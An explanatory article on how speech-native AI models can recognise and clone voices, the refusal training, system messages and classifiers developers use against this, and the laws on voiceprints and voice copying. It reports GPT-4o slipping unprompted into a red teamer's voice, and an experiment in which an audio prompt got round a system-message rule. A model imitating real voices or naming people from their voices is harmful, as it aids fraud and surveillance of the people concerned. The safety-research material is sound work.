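# Training speech-native AI models to refuse speaker identification and voice imitation

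## What are speech-native models, and what are they trained not to do?

A speech-native model, also called an end-to-end model, is a language model that takes in sound and usually answers in sound, without first transcribing the speech. *C3* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, lists the audio version of OpenAI's GPT-4o as the first end-to-end model to give fluent spoken replies; later ones include Moshi, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), which announced a newer family of voice models, reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation.

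A speech-native model takes in and produces sound directly, so it can tell who is speaking as well as what they say, and it can reproduce a voice from a recording. Some developers train their models not to name a person from the voice alone and not to speak in any voice the developer has not approved.

### Cascaded and speech-native designs

Older voice assistants are cascaded systems, which chain together three programs: a speech recogniser, a text model and a speech synthesiser. Early versions of Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri worked this way, and so did ChatGPT's first voice mode (He, Qi and colleagues, *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, 2025).

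Suppose a man in his kitchen sighs and says, "Great, another late train. When does it get here?" He has a Glasgow accent, and a child is singing behind him. In a cascaded system, the recogniser transcribes the recording, and the text model receives only those two sentences. The transcript leaves out the sigh, the accent and the child's singing, and "Great" could be read as good news. The text model writes a reply, perhaps "It should arrive at 6:42", and the synthesiser reads it aloud in a voice its developer built in. Nothing the text model writes can make the synthesiser sound like the man.

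Given the same request, a speech-native system instead cuts the recording into short slices and converts each slice into a form that the language model can process. In many designs, that form is a discrete code called an audio token. A slammed door becomes a few audio tokens, just as a spoken syllable does, so the model receives the man's words together with his sigh, his accent, the singing child and the sound of his voice. The model then predicts the audio tokens of its reply one after another, much as a text model predicts words. These tokens carry both the words and the voice of the reply, and a decoder turns them into sound.

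Audio tokens let engineers apply the methods of language modelling directly to speech, according to *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025), a review of the field. The review also finds that models trained only on speech still have trouble staying coherent over long stretches, so researchers often start from a text model or mix text with speech in training. Some models take continuous measurements of the sound as input instead of discrete tokens. The choice affects how much of a voice reaches the model. Luo, Zhou and colleagues warn in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) that tokenising can discard acoustic detail, while continuous input preserves more of it and gives attackers more to exploit.

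Developers changed designs mainly for speed and expression. According to OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026), each program in the older chain had to wait for the one before it, and the system ignored cues such as tone and pacing. GPT-4o answers speech after 320 milliseconds on average, close to the delay in human conversation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model's safety document. GPT-Live, the 2026 model family, also processes incoming speech while it is talking. It passes harder questions to a separate model, GPT-5.5, and keeps the conversation going in the meantime, which brings back a little of the old division of labour.

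An experiment by He and colleagues shows that a speaker's voice can change GPT-4o's answer even when the words are the same. They had 43 synthetic voices, 20 male and 23 female, say the same sentence about being a great construction worker, then asked GPT-4o whether the speaker should get a promotion. It recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 34.8% of the female ones. With a sentence about selling makeup, the figures were 45% and 26%. Other versions of the test showed a smaller gap or none, so these numbers are a poor measure of how biased the model is in general. In a cascaded system with an accurate recogniser, the text model would have received the same words for every voice and none of the sound.

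### Recognising and copying voices

Several tasks that sound alike in ordinary speech have separate names in this field, and developers' rules treat them differently.

Speaker identification means naming a speaker from the sound of their voice. People do it when they answer the telephone and recognize their brother from his "hello". Speaker verification is a narrower task, which is to decide whether two recordings come from the same person, without naming anyone. A bank's telephone line does this when it compares a caller's voice with a recording the customer made on opening the account. The bank already has a name from the account number, so it only needs to check whether the voices match.

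Software for speaker identification and voice imitation commonly relies on a speaker embedding, a vector of numbers that summarises how a voice sounds. Similar voices have similar vectors. Two voicemails from the same receptionist would have nearly identical vectors, whatever she said in each, while a voicemail from her colleague would have a less similar one. An embedding that is distinctive enough can serve as a voiceprint, which several privacy laws treat as biometric data, like a fingerprint.

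Attribute inference means guessing traits such as age, gender or accent from a voice. GPT-4o may offer a hedged opinion on traits a listener could plausibly work out from audio, such as accent, but OpenAI trained it to decline questions about traits a listener could not, such as intelligence or religious belief.

Voice imitation means producing speech that sounds like a particular real person, as a comedian does in an impression of the prime minister. When software copies the voice from a recording, this is usually called cloning. A preset voice, by contrast, is an output voice that the developer has approved, usually one recorded with a paid actor. Car navigation systems often let drivers choose between preset voices. ChatGPT offers nine of them.

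### The two restrictions

A model trained not to identify speakers by voice may still name a person when the words in a recording identify them. If a recording begins "Hi, this is Anna from the clinic", the model may report that the speaker is Anna. OpenAI gives a harder pair of cases for GPT-4o. The model should name Abraham Lincoln when an unknown person recites "four score and seven years ago", because the words are his, but it should decline to name a celebrity who says a random sentence. The user might ask the same question in both cases, so the model has to tell whether the words or only the voice could supply the name.

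The restriction on voices applies whether or not a user asks for an imitation. If a user uploads a clip of a colleague and requests a speech in the colleague's voice, the model should decline. But a model that continues a stretch of audio can also slip into the voice it has just received, as OpenAI saw on rare occasions while testing GPT-4o. A rule about which requests to refuse cannot cover this case, because the user made no request, so developers restrict the model's output to its preset voice.

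Refusals of this kind have a precedent in image models. In 2023, OpenAI trained GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, to decline to name people from their faces. OpenAI's testers drew on that work when they examined GPT-4o, although GPT-4V only reads images and so poses no problem comparable to speaking in someone else's voice.

### The harms in view

Impersonation fraud is the most concrete of the harms. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, put claimed losses from "distress" scams in 2025 at more than $5 million. In these scams, a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble and demands money at once. The report's better-known figure, $893 million across 22,364 complaints, is a poor measure of voice-cloning fraud because it covers every kind of fraud in which AI was mentioned, most of it investment fraud.

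The $5 million figure could be too low or too high. The bureau counts a complaint as AI-related only when the victim mentions AI, as the trade publication PPC Land points out, so it misses people who never suspected a clone. Victims can also suspect a clone where there was none. CNN's *AI 'voice cloning' scams are on the rise* describes the case of Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian who sent thousands of dollars in May 2026 after a call that sounded like her daughter in distress. She then called her daughter, who was at work. Del Mastro suspects AI, but no recording or investigation has confirmed it. In an AFP report published by The Straits Times as *'20 minutes of terror'*, Amit Gupta of the voice-security company Pindrop says that a distressed voice may need to be believable for only a few seconds, and that many such scams do not need a perfect clone.

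The same report describes a wide range of cloning apps, many of them free, that anyone can find with a simple search. Fraudsters therefore have little need for a speech-native assistant, and restricting assistants will not end voice-clone fraud. The more modest case for the restriction is that an assistant that cloned voices on request would make cloning available to all its users, and could hold a conversation in the stolen voice, which a recording cannot do.

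Fake recordings can do harm even when nobody steals money. A fabricated clip of a candidate conceding an election, or of a manager insulting her staff, can do damage before anyone disproves it. OpenAI lists the spread of false information, along with fraud, among its reasons for limiting GPT-4o's voices.

Speaker identification raises a different worry, surveillance. A person who speaks in a café, on a bus or in the background of a stranger's video usually expects to be anonymous to most people present. A widely available assistant that could identify people by voice would weaken that expectation. OpenAI is chiefly concerned about private individuals, but also about obscure recordings of public ones, such as a politician overheard at dinner. He and colleagues add that heavy users of these systems might become identifiable without having agreed to it. Their tests used mostly public figures,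 whose voices are plentiful online, so the danger to private people is so far inferred from what the models can do with famous ones.

### Three layers of enforcement

A developer can impose the restrictions through the model's training, the instructions that accompany each conversation, and separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs.

The training layer is refusal training. It is part of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict words and sounds from a very large body of data. Developers collect requests the model should decline, pair each with the reply they want, and adjust the network's weights to make that reply more probable. Another method uses two replies to the same request, with the better one marked, and makes the model more likely to give that one. Both methods also need examples of similar requests that the model should answer, such as the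 one about the Lincoln quotation, which resembles the request it should decline about the celebrity's random sentence. Without these examples, the model learns to over-refuse, which means declining requests that the developer's own rules allow.

Refusal training makes a model less likely to give certain answers, but it does not necessarily remove the information that made those answers possible, and a differently worded request can sometimes bring the old behaviour back. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI had testers probe the model for impersonation, speaker identification and other risks with every outside safeguard switched off, to see how much the training achieves by itself.

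Developers put instructions in the system message, which comes before the conversation and which users normally do not see. They can rewrite it in minutes, much faster than they can retrain the model. During the limited first trial of Advanced Voice Mode, for example, OpenAI instructed GPT-4o not to sing at all. A speech-native model's system message can contain audio as well as text, and GPT-4o's includes a sample of the voice it should use.

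An instruction that works on text can fail when the input is audio. He and colleagues told GPT-4o in a system message to refuse any request to infer a person's emotions at work. They then played it 174 clips of actors speaking neutral sentences in a happy or an angry tone, described the setting as a law office, and added a user message that pressed for an answer. The model refused for only 43.1% of the clips. Given only the transcripts, it refused every time. The test used one model and one scenario, and it concerned emotion rather than identity, so it gives no failure rate for speaker identification.

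The outermost layer consists of classifiers, separate models that sort inputs or outputs into allowed and disallowed. For GPT-Live, OpenAI runs classifiers on both inputs and outputs during the conversation, and the system can steer the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or end the call. Many classifiers read only a transcript. They can find a name in a reply, though they may not be able to tell whether the model got it from the speaker's words or from the voice. A transcript doesn't record how the reply sounded, so detecting an unapproved voice requires an output voice classifier, which compares the generated audio with the preset voice and has to finish before the listener has heard much of the sentence.

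## What do developers' rules and the law forbid?

Developers' written rules cover voice imitation more fully than speaker identification. In two documents, OpenAI forbids its users to copy a person's voice without consent, but neither document has a rule against asking a model who is speaking in a recording. Amazon has published an account of its tests for unwanted imitation, but it does not mention naming speakers. The law tends to cover identification more fully. Privacy statutes in Illinois, California and the European Union restrict the use of voiceprints, while protection against voice copying in the United States depends largely on the state.

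A developer can forbid its users from doing something, train its model to refuse to do it, or both. Usage policies and service terms are part of a contract, and a user who breaks them can lose their account. A system card or technical report describes what the developer did to the model. ChatGPT may therefore refuse to identify a speaker from their voice even if the request breaks no rule that binds the user.

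### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid users from using a person's voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A separate clause forbids impersonation, fraud and scams. A tenant who fakes a recording of her landlord agreeing to lower the rent breaks both rules. A song in a prime minister's voice, clearly announced as a parody, might break neither. ChatGPT should still decline to sing it, because the model may speak only in its preset voices.

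The same policies have no clause on naming a speaker from a recording. The nearest one bans real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. It would stop a shop from using microphones to recognise customers as they walk in, but it doesn't cover someone who uploads last week's voicemail and asks who left it, because that identification is neither in real time nor in a public space. Some requests to name a speaker could fall under a broader ban on compromising other people's privacy, which covers profiling them or distributing their private information without permission. That ban would probably apply to a stalker trying to unmask an anonymous caller, but probably not to someone who has forgotten which cousin rang.

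OpenAI's written rules are stricter about faces than about voices. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, forbid using image and video features to help identify a person, but have no matching clause for audio. The usage policies also ban facial recognition databases built without the subjects' consent but do not mention voice databases. It is hard to see a difference in harm that would explain the gap, since a photograph of a stranger on a train and a recording of her telephone call can both be used to find out her name.

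The service terms go further on imitation in a clause about Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that lets business customers create a synthetic voice from a written description, such as "an elderly Welshman, hoarse and unhurried". Customers may not use it to reproduce any person's voice without express consent and all the necessary rights. The terms make no exception for imitations that wouldn't deceive anyone. Customers must also disclose that the speech is AI-generated, leave OpenAI's indicators of AI origin in place and hold their own users to the same conditions. OpenAI normally promises business customers some protection against lawsuits over its models' output, but not for Prompt-to-Voice, so it wouldn't indemnify a customer sued by an actor over a voice that sounds like his.

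Even when the voice is approved, users may use speech from ChatGPT's voice conversations only for non-commercial purposes and may not distribute it as a standalone recording.

OpenAI has been less explicit about speaker identification in its newer models than it was in 2024, when it said it had trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice. When it announced GPT-Live in July 2026, OpenAI promised predefined voices and safeguards against imitating real people, but did not mention speaker identification. Testers had checked whether the model would identify speakers, but in the system card OpenAI gave no results and did not describe how the model should respond. OpenAI also reported in the card that the model's behaviour on voice cloning and impersonation was already "policy-compliant by default" in early testing, so it focused on other risks, but it published no figures for that finding.

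OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. An earlier edition included an instruction to always use the preset voice, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI argues that such documents matter because people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does before they can question it. If ChatGPT refuses to name a speaker, the user would not find the reason in OpenAI's current usage policies or service terms.

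The usage policies also restrict outside checks by forbidding "unsolicited safety testing" and any attempt to get round OpenAI's safeguards. For their 2025 study, He and colleagues tested GPT-4o's refusals under a safe harbour, an exemption that OpenAI allowed for good-faith safety research. Without an exemption or an invitation, a researcher who tests whether the refusals hold could lose access to the model.

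### Amazon's reports

Amazon sells Nova Sonic, a speech-native model, to businesses that want to build voice agents. In its technical report on the model, first published in April 2025, Amazon says it checked that generated voices stay faithful to predefined profiles. It also had testers look for "voice drift and imitation". Drift means the voice changes from the one the business chose. For example, a hotel's booking agent might start a call with one woman's voice and end it sounding like another woman, or like the caller. Rohit Prasad, who led the work at Amazon, told VentureBeat that the company had added "strong guardrails to prevent voice cloning or unwanted mimicry".

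The report's section on responsible AI does not mention speaker identification. Amazon did compare the model's performance across speakers of different ages, genders and accents to test whether it serves them equally well, but a model could pass that test and still name every speaker it recognised.

Amazon's *Nova 2 Sonic* followed in December 2025. In its technical report on the Nova 2 family, Amazon mentions neither voice imitation nor speaker identification in its account of safety testing, although it does report adapting its automated tests to the Sonic models' new features. In its May 2026 release notes, Amazon (2026) reports 52% less drift on an internal customer-service dataset. It lists this as an improvement in speech quality, alongside fewer misread telephone numbers and addresses, whereas in 2025 it had treated much the same fault as a matter of privacy and security.

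Amazon may well train its models not to name speakers. A business choosing a voice agent could not tell from these reports.

| Document | Naming a speaker from the voice | Imitating a real person's voice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies, November 2026 | Forbidden to users in real time in public spaces; no rule on recordings | Forbidden to users without consent, where it could confuse authenticity |
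| OpenAI, service terms, November 2026 | No rule for audio; forbidden to users for images and video | Forbidden to users of Prompt-to-Voice without express consent |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o system card, August 2024 | Model trained to refuse | Model trained on preset voices, with a classifier on its output |
| OpenAI, GPT-Live system card, July 2026 | Listed as tested; no result or rule | Listed as tested; "policy-compliant by default" |
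| Amazon, Nova Sonic report, 2025 | Not mentioned | Predefined voices; tests for drift and imitation |
| Amazon, Nova 2 report, December 2025 | Not mentioned in the safety section | Not mentioned in the safety section |

Both companies also have frameworks for the most serious risks, with thresholds that a new model must not cross without further safeguards. Amazon's covers weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and automated AI research, and OpenAI checked GPT-Live for much the same categories. Neither list includes voice cloning or speaker identification. The restrictions on voices are therefore ordinary product policy, which a company can revise by editing a web page.

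### Models that offer cloning as a feature

A company's rules for its own service do not apply when someone else runs its model on their own computer. A person who downloads an openly released model can run it without a fixed list of voices, a hidden system message or an output classifier. Some developers release speech models designed to take a short recording from the user and speak in a similar voice. These include MiniCPM-o, from the Chinese group OpenBMB, NVIDIA's PersonaPlex, and CSM, a speech generator from the company Sesame.

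When people can run a model on their own computers, the main restraint on imitation is the licence and whatever the developer asks of users. Sesame released CSM under Apache 2.0, a general software licence with no terms about voices. In the notes that accompany the model, Sesame separately asks users not to mimic real people without their consent. It has no account to close if someone ignores the request, so a person who clones a neighbour's voice on a laptop at home is, in practice, answerable only to the law.

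### Laws against copying a voice

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is one of the most direct statutes. It gives people a property right in their voice and covers simulations as well as recordings, so a singer can sue someone who publishes a song with a simulation of her voice. Anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation can also be liable.

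The words "primary purpose" probably protect general assistants. People use ChatGPT for tasks such as planning meals and practising Spanish, so cloning would not be its main purpose even if it occasionally slipped into a user's voice. It would be much easier to sue the maker of an app sold as a way to make celebrities say anything. Open models with a reference-voice feature fall somewhere in between. Their developers can point to lawful uses, such as giving a patient who is losing his speech a synthetic version of his own voice.

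The federal NO FAKES bill, which its sponsors reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness, and let people demand that online platforms remove unauthorised replicas. It is still a bill, so for now a victim in another state has to rely on that state's law or on general laws against fraud and defamation.

The EU's AI Act addresses voice imitation mainly by requiring disclosure. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio must mark it in a form that software can detect, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. OpenAI has added a watermark called SynthID to supported GPT-Live audio since July 2026, and Amazon embeds one in all of Nova Sonic's speech. A watermark can help a newsroom check a suspicious clip afterward, but it does little for someone on the phone who has to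 decide quickly whether the caller is really their grandson.

### Laws on recognising a voice

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers voiceprints as well as fingerprints and face scans. A company must get informed written consent before collecting a voiceprint. If a smart speaker company creates voiceprints so that its device can show each member of a household the right calendar, it needs consent from each of them, and from any visitor whose voiceprint it makes. People can sue under BIPA without waiting for a regulator to act, and the statute sets the damages. According to He and colleagues, plaintiffs file hundreds of these suits a year, many of them about facial recognition.

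California's Consumer Privacy Act covers voice recordings from which someone could extract a voiceprint, even if the company holding them hasn't made one. Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits processing biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a person, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Article 9 therefore covers a bank that matches callers' voices against stored voiceprints. If the bank keeps the same calls to train its staff, it is still handling personal data, but it isn't using the voices to identify anyone.

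The AI Act bans real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement, with some exceptions. OpenAI's usage policies contain a ban in nearly the same words but apply it to all users. The act also prohibits systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical and safety uses, and OpenAI has copied that rule. He et al. doubt that developers can reliably comply with the emotion rule, because a speech-native model may be unable to ignore cues in a speaker's voice.

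The AI Act classes other systems for remote biometric identification as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The EU's Omnibus amendments of 2026 postponed those duties until December 2027. Even then, they probably will not apply to a general assistant. The act defines these systems by their purpose, identifying people, and describes them as typically comparing a person's data with a reference database. A speech-native model that recognises a newsreader does so without such a database, and its developer did not build it to identify people.

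### Does a model contain voiceprints?

The same difficulty arises under the privacy statutes. A bank's verification system stores a separate voiceprint for each customer, which an engineer can find and delete when the customer closes their account. A speech-native model has no such file. Whatever it learned about a newsreader's voice is spread across billions of numerical weights that also encode unrelated knowledge, such as French grammar. It is unsettled whether this counts as possessing the newsreader's voiceprint, and BIPA lists voiceprints without defining them.

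He and colleagues argue that it might. GPT-4o could name public figures from clips that appeared after its training data ended, even when the transcript alone did not identify the speaker. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to connect voices with names. Other clues in the recordings, such as the acoustics of a familiar studio, may have helped, but probably do not explain the whole result. He and colleagues compare the model to facial recognition systems, whose makers have faced claims that their software stores "face geometry" in breach of BIPA.

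Counting only a separate file as a voiceprint would also let a company train a network to recognise its customers, delete the original database and go on identifying them as before. At least one court has read the statute broadly. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a federal judge in Illinois let a customer's claim proceed over a drive-through ordering system that allegedly analysed features of his voice such as pitch. That early ruling addressed whether the claim was plausible, and it did not concern the weights of a language model.

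The contrary argument is that a voiceprint must be able to identify someone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that numerical "face signatures" computed from photographs fell outside BIPA because they could not identify anyone. On that reasoning, a model that recognises a few hundred celebrities would at most hold voiceprints of those celebrities, not of the thousands of other people who may have spoken in its training data, on podcasts or in the background of videos. A plaintiff would have to show that the model can recognise her own voice, which would be harder to prove if the model refuses to name speakers.

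Even if a developer proves that its model refuses to identify speakers, the refusal may not help it legally. BIPA requires consent when a company collects a voiceprint, even if the company never tells anyone whose it is. If training the model counts as collection, teaching it to refuse afterwards would not remove the need for consent. Refusal training could help more under the GDPR, because a developer can offer it as evidence that identifying people was never the purpose. A model that could not recognise voices at all would be easier to defend under either law.

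When a user talks to the model, the developer usually knows which account the resulting audio tokens or continuous measurements came from. If those tokens or measurements carry enough detail to identify that user again later, they resemble the bank's voiceprint more closely than the model's weights do. Luo and colleagues' finding that continuous input preserves more of a voice than tokens do could then matter in court, as could how long the developer keeps the data. Under BIPA, though, even prompt deletion would not make up for a lack of consent.

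## Why can a model copy or recognise a voice without being built to?

A speech-native model can learn to copy and recognise voices from its basic training task of predicting the next short slice of a recording. Experiments support this explanation well for imitation, but it is a plausible hypothesis for recognition, with little direct evidence.

### Predicting the next slice of sound

Write a recording as a sequence of audio tokens: a_1, a_2, a_3 and so on. At each step t, the model computes

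p(a_t | a_1, …, a_{t−1}, text)

The model computes the probability of each possible next token, given all the earlier audio and any accompanying text, such as an instruction. During training, software runs the model on real recordings and adjusts the model's weights to make the token that came next more probable. To generate speech, the software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats.

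The formula has no term for the speaker, but the voice still affects the result. A child and a deep-voiced man make different sounds when they say the same vowel, so tokens that preserve the sound will usually differ too. Splitting the prediction in two brings the speaker into view:

p(a_t | past) = Σ_s p(s | past) × p(a_t | past, s)

Here "past" stands for everything before step t, and s runs over the voices that might be speaking next. The first factor is the probability that a given voice speaks next, and the second is the probability that this voice would make that sound. A model doesn't have to compute the two separately, but to predict well it has to reach nearly the same answer as if it did.

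In a radio interview where the presenter and guest swap every ten seconds, recorded at 50 slices a second, the voice changes only once in 500 slices. If the guest is speaking in one slice, she will almost certainly be speaking in the next, so a model that gave much probability to other voices would do badly in training. The most likely continuation therefore keeps the same speaker and, for the same reason, the echo of the studio and the hum of the air conditioning.

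### Early demonstrations

Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022), in *AudioLM*, trained a model only to predict speech, using 60,000 hours of English recordings without transcripts or speaker labels. Given three seconds of speech from people who were not in the training data, the model generated the next seven. A separate classifier that could tell 291 speakers apart attributed 92.6% of the continuations to the person in the prompt, compared with the 0.3% expected from guessing.

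AudioLM uses semantic tokens, which carry mainly the words, and acoustic tokens, which carry the voice and the recording conditions. When the researchers supplied only the semantic tokens of a recording, the model spoke the same sentence in a different voice, and a classifier identified the original speaker just 3.2% of the time. The model evidently took the voice from the acoustic tokens in the prompt. A version trained on acoustic tokens alone kept the speaker's voice but produced something close to babble, so a model can learn to continue a voice without learning to produce coherent speech.

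The copies were good enough to fool people in short clips. Ten raters listened to ten-second clips, knowing that the first three seconds were real, and judged whether the rest was real or synthetic. They were right 51.2% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

A few months later, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) described VALL-E, a Microsoft system that reads out a given text in the voice of a three-second sample. Unlike AudioLM, VALL-E was designed for cloning, but the network that generates the first and most important layer of the sound had no special training in it. That network learned to predict the next token in recordings of about 7,000 speakers, so every stretch of speech served as a prompt for whatever followed. To clone a voice, the researchers put the sample at the front of the sequence and had the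 network continue it. A second network, which fills in finer detail, did train with a three-second sample as a guide.

Wang and colleagues measured voice similarity with speaker verification software, which scores pairs of recordings from −1 to 1. VALL-E's speech scored 0.580 against the sample. Pairs of real recordings from the same person scored 0.754, and YourTTS, the best earlier system they tested, scored 0.337. When only the second network received the sample, VALL-E's score fell to 0.236. Listeners rated the similarity of VALL-E's voices at 4.38 out of 5, close to the 4.5 they gave real recordings.

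VALL-E did less well on a second set of speakers with more varied accents, where listeners gave it 3.81 and real recordings 4.29. Wang and colleagues attributed this partly to their training data, which was audiobooks with few such accents. On the accented set, the software's similarity score rose from 0.382 with three seconds of speech to 0.484 with ten. A person who talks to an assistant for several minutes supplies far more speech than that.

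Later systems work on the same principle. *VALL-E 2* (2024) claims to clone a voice from a short sample with results that match human speech. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) reports the same behaviour in a more general speech-native model. Before any training as an assistant, the model can continue a short clip while keeping the speaker's voice and rhythm, and even any applause. Its developers tested it on single speakers and also on debates and interviews, which are close to an assistant's situation in conversation.

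### How a model can run past its own turn

Suppose a woman asks a voice assistant about a bus. Each token represents one slice of audio, and there are 50 slices a second (the numbers are invented). The sequence opens with a three-second sample of the preset voice, a man's, in tokens 1 to 150. The woman takes two seconds to ask "When's the next bus?", adding tokens 151 to 250. Token 251 is a marker that ends her turn. The model answers "In ten minutes" in a second and a half, with tokens 252 to 326. At position 327 it should produce a second marker, which ends its turn and signals the software to stop and listen.

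That marker is a token with a probability, like any other. If the model gives it 99.9%, then in about one in a thousand replies the software will pick a different token and keep generating. The sequence now contains a question in one voice and a complete answer in another. In recorded conversations, the person who asked the question usually speaks next, perhaps to say "Great, thanks". The woman's voice is therefore a likely continuation, and her question provides two seconds of it to copy. The model may then generate her next turn in her voice, though she never asked for an imitation.

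Some developers depend on the model's ability to copy a voice from context, so they cannot just remove it. GPT-4o's system message contains a sample of the approved voice, and OpenAI acknowledges that it uses the model's ability to generate voices for ChatGPT's own speech. During a conversation, the model could continue in at least two voices, the sample voice or the user's, and post-training has to teach it to use the sample voice.

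### The GPT-4o case

In the August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI published a recording of the model copying a voice unprompted. The model was talking with a red teamer, one of the outside testers who probed it for faults before release, when it burst out with "No!" and began to continue the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI classed this as unintentional voice generation and said it had seen "rare instances" during testing, but did not say how many, or in how many conversations.

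In a footnote, OpenAI linked some of the instances to very short, often inaudible messages from users. People produce these when they cough or talk to the model in a noisy place, such as when using it hands-free in a car. It added that live voice conversations have more turns than typed ones, and that these turns are more often cut off or malformed.

OpenAI did not say why a cough or a broken turn should lead the model to speak like the user. The mechanism in the bus example may explain this, but that is an inference. If a cough counts as a complete turn, or a reply breaks off halfway, the markers between turns fall in places where they seldom fell in training. The model then has weaker evidence about whose turn it is, especially after a word like "No!" that either speaker might say, and the user's voice becomes a more probable continuation.

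OpenAI's description also fits another explanation, that the model may have stayed in its own turn but finished its sentence in the tester's voice. The words could help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that has run past its turn should start saying what the user might say, while one that has only switched voices should continue its answer. Since the model continued "the sentence", the second explanation is at least as good as the first. OpenAI could check the probability the model gave to the end-of-turn marker just before the voice changed, but the system card doesn't report it.

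Both explanations depend on the model having learned to continue a voice from context, and neither requires it to intend to imitate anyone. A model trained on human conversation will sometimes generate a "No!" just as it generates other common words, although the outburst sounds like a protest and makes the recording unsettling.

### From a voice to a name

To name a speaker, a model must have learned to connect the speaker's voice with their name. Imitation does not require this connection. AudioLM could continue a stranger's voice without any information about who the stranger was.

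He and colleagues suggest that models learn to connect voices with identities from training data in which the two occur together. For example, a podcaster introduces herself at the start of each episode, or a television presenter names a guest who then speaks for ten minutes, and the video's title may repeat the name. Next-token prediction rewards a model for using these pairings. When a recording begins "Welcome back, I'm", the next word is a name, and the speaker's voice is the best clue to which one. A model that has processed hundreds of episodes can learn to give that podcaster's name a high probability from her voice alone. It can then make the same prediction when a user uploads a clip and asks who is speaking.

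Recognition is the same process as imitation, except that the model uses earlier sound to predict a name instead of more sound.

GPT-4o's success at naming public figures from new clips fits the hypothesis, which He and colleagues called likely but did not test. OpenAI confirms that GPT-4o's training data included audio and video, but does not say how often names accompanied the voices. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by training two models on the same recordings, with the speakers' voices disguised for one, and comparing how many people each could name. He and colleagues propose disguising voices as a safeguard, and noted in 2025 that its use in audio language models was still unexplored.

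If the hypothesis is right, whether a model can name a speaker depends on how much of that person's recorded speech comes with their name attached. A newsreader has thousands of hours, while a plumber who has never appeared online has none, so the model could not name him from his voice. A local councillor with forty recorded meetings on the council's website is somewhere in between. Nobody has published an estimate of how much named speech a model needs.

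### Poor judges of whether a voice has changed

*SpeakerSleuth* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine audio models notice when one speaker is swapped for another in the middle of a conversation. The models did badly, although a model that can name a newsreader by her voice might be expected to notice the change.

The researchers made three versions of each of 606 dialogues, for 1,818 test items. The first version left the chosen speaker's five turns unchanged. In the second, software converted one of those turns to a voice of the opposite sex, and in the third, it converted the turn to the most similar voice available. The models also received a reference recording of the speaker, at least three seconds long, and had to decide whether all five turns came from the same person.

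Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best, with 60.1% correct over the three versions. A program that answered "inconsistent" every time would have scored 66.7%, because two thirds of the items contained a changed voice. The audio version of GPT-4o scored 45.1%. It accepted 72.9% of the unaltered dialogues but detected only 32.8% of the switches between a male and a female voice.

Eight of the nine models got worse at detecting those switches when Lee and colleagues added the other speakers' lines as text. GPT-4o's detection rate fell to 6.3%, and Gemini's fell from 70.3% to 3.3%. Only Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal improved. The researchers conclude that the models rely more on whether the text is coherent than on the sound. If the written dialogue reads smoothly, most of them answer that the speaker is the same, even when a man's voice has replaced a woman's.

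| Model | Test | Audio only | With the other speakers' lines as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Accepts an unaltered speaker | 72.9% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4o | Notices a switch between male and female voices | 32.8% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Accepts an unaltered speaker | 40.8% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Notices a switch between male and female voices | 70.3% | 3.3% |

GPT-4o did much better when it could compare voices directly. Given three candidate recordings for a missing turn, it chose the right speaker 82.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The model can clearly detect differences between voices, but it has more trouble deciding how large a difference means a different person when it has no alternatives to compare. Standard speaker embeddings, which are designed for this kind of comparison, averaged between 93% and 99% on the same task.

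Other work also suggests that general audio models make little use of voice information until they are trained to. *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?* (2025) finds that these models are limited at speaker verification without special training, and that a modest amount of training improves them substantially. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) comes close to the best dedicated systems by feeding a ready-made speaker embedding into the model. Because a separate program produces the embedding, that result is weaker evidence of what the model had learned by itself.

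### Famous and unfamiliar voices

These findings can both be true, because naming a famous speaker and comparing two unfamiliar voices draw on different knowledge. The model may have learned from many hours of recordings to link a famous voice to a name, and it can use that link when asked "who is this?" It has no such link for an unfamiliar voice, so it has to judge from a few seconds of speech which differences come from the speaker and which from mood or microphone. Similarly, someone who recognises her brother's voice at once may be unable to tell whether the same stranger left two voicemails.

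The text also played a different role in each test. In the naming test by He and colleagues, the words neither helped nor misled GPT-4o much. In the hardest condition of SpeakerSleuth, the written dialogue pointed to the wrong answer. A model that relies on text could do well in the first test and badly in the second.

The difference between famous and unfamiliar voices is still a conjecture. The recordings in SpeakerSleuth include actors from *Friends* and the *Harry Potter* films as well as people in ordinary business meetings, but Lee and colleagues did not compare the speakers by fame. GPT-4o chose the right recording 84.4% of the time for the film and television dialogues and 89.1% for the meetings, which gives no sign that fame helps with matching. But the meetings set is small, and the recordings differ in much besides how well known the speakers are.

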